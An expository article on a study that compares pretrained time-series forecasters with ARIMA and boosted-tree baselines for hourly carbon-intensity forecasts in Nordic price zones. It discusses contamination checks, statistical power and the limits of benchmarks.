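The carbon intensity of electricity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour. A factory that can choose when to run its machines could use forecasts of carbon intensity to run them when electricity is cleaner. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) compared forecasts of hourly carbon intensity up to 96 hours ahead in nine Nordic price zones. The pretrained forecasters were Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, which Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026.

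Nicolaysen had built both baselines, a seasonal ARIMA model and a boosted-tree model, for an earlier software package and left them unchanged, so they were not weakened for the new comparison. They are not necessarily strong, however, because the ARIMA model has a daily cycle but no weekly one, and the tree model uses only 24 past values of the series. Both were fitted to data that ended about a year before each test, though they received recent values when forecasting. The networks received the latest 8,192 hours of data, or 341 days.

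The study has two parts. The first covers 361 forecast dates in 2025, which may overlap with the networks' training data. The second is a later test on 14 forecast dates from 16 to 29 October 2026, after the release of all three networks. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the outcome:

| Method | 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 6.21% | 8.01% |
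| Timestral, 5 million parameters | 6.25% | 8.42% |
| Chronos-2 | 6.40% | 8.49% |
| Boosted trees | 7.35% | 9.22% |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 7.56% | 9.33% |

In 2025, the networks' errors were 15% to 18% below ARIMA's, and each network beat ARIMA in all nine zones. In October 2026, all three networks again had lower errors than both baselines. Before running any network, Nicolaysen had calculated that 14 dates were enough to reliably detect only differences of 2.99 percentage points or more, and had committed to drawing no conclusion from smaller ones. The differences were between 0.73 and 1.33 points, so the official result is "not determined".

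This rule was cautious because its threshold came from the difference between ARIMA and the tree model, which varied more in 2025 than the differences between the networks and the baselines. Four of the six comparisons in October were significant at the usual 5% level. But those p-values are fragile, because the 14 overlapping four-day forecasts cover only 17 days, about as much as four non-overlapping forecasts. The data also had defects. In one zone the carbon intensity stayed at exactly 24 grams throughout, and in another more than half of the hourly values were estimates that filled gaps. Excluding the three zones with filled values slightly increased the networks' lead.

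The study registered its plan on 2 November 2026, and a program was then scheduled to issue new forecasts every day, before most of the outcomes are known. Over time, these forecasts will provide a live test, which the October data could not.

### Harder and easier periods

The smaller Timestral network's error was 35% higher in October 2026 than in 2025. ARIMA's error rose by 23% and the tree model's by 26%, although neither had trained on the 2025 test data, so most of the network's increase probably came from the later period being harder to forecast. If only the network had been tested, the increase could have been mistaken for evidence that contamination had lowered its 2025 error.

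Comparing the network's lead over a baseline in the two periods removes the part of the change that affects both methods equally:

$$\text{change in lead}=(B_{\text{old}}-N_{\text{old}})-(B_{\text{new}}-N_{\text{new}})$$

$B$ is the baseline's error and $N$ is the network's. For the smaller Timestral and ARIMA, the lead shrank by 0.39 points, from 1.31 to 0.92. None of the six comparisons exceeded the threshold Nicolaysen had set in advance for possible contamination. But the test used so few dates that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

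Even a clear change in the network's lead would not prove contamination, because the 2025 data cover all four seasons and the new data cover half of one month. If October's conditions happened to suit ARIMA, the lead would shrink without contamination. An easier period can also hide contamination, because the network's error stays low even after it loses the advantage that contamination gave it.

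Averages taken over different dates can be misleading, as TS-Arena's results show. On hourly data, Chronos-2 had a worse average MASE than the largest Chronos-Bolt (0.751 against 0.718), yet its Elo rating was 115 points higher. Chronos-2 entered only in October, while Chronos-Bolt's average covers the whole year. The autumn and winter rounds were probably harder, with Chronos-2 usually doing better in the rounds they shared. A useful test therefore compares all methods on the same dates, preferably over at least a year.

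### Cycles, shifts, zeros and covariates

TS-Arena's separate results for each kind of data show where a pretrained forecaster gains most. The table gives the reduction in MASE from using the largest Chronos-Bolt instead of seasonal naive, over nearly all of 2025:

| Data | Prices | Generation | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| German platform, 15-minute steps | 20% | 25% | 60% |
| German platform, hourly steps | 25% | 4% | 64% |
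| US platform, 15-minute steps | 28% | 27% | 20% |
| US platform, hourly steps | 22% | 14% | 20% |

The network's advantage was largest for German electricity consumption, which has strong daily and weekly patterns. A statistical model with both cycles might have achieved much of the same gain, but the comparison included none. Regular cycles don't guarantee such a large advantage, since the error reduction for American consumption was only 20%. On two Shanghai temperature series in LiveHouse-TS, the seasonal naive forecast had about half of ARIMA's error. TimesFM-2.5 improved on seasonal naive by only 11% and 28%, so much of its lead over ARIMA came from ARIMA's failure to capture a simple daily pattern.

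Neither state-space models nor neural networks forecast sudden shifts well in examples from LiveHouse-TS. When the Potomac's flow dropped just after the forecast began, every highlighted method overestimated the flow for the rest of the period. When air pollution in Shanghai rose sharply, several networks forecast a rise but underestimated it, while ARIMA's forecast stayed near the old level. Over all the forecasts, TimesFM-2.5's error was still 34% lower than ARIMA's for the river and 27% lower for pollution.

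Benchmarks other than Impermanent underrepresent series with many zeros. TS-Arena left out series for electricity generated from hard coal and natural gas because these plants often produce nothing for long periods and then run briefly at high output. The timing depends on weather and demand, but the platform does not supply data on either, so all the methods had very large errors. Excluding these series made the benchmark easier and its average errors less relevant to forecasts for spare parts or slow-moving products.

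No method received covariates in any of the four tests, although covariates had clearly helped Chronos-2 on fev-bench. Weather forecasts could be especially useful covariates for wind power and carbon intensity. ARIMA can use covariates too, so adding them could widen or narrow the gap between the two families.
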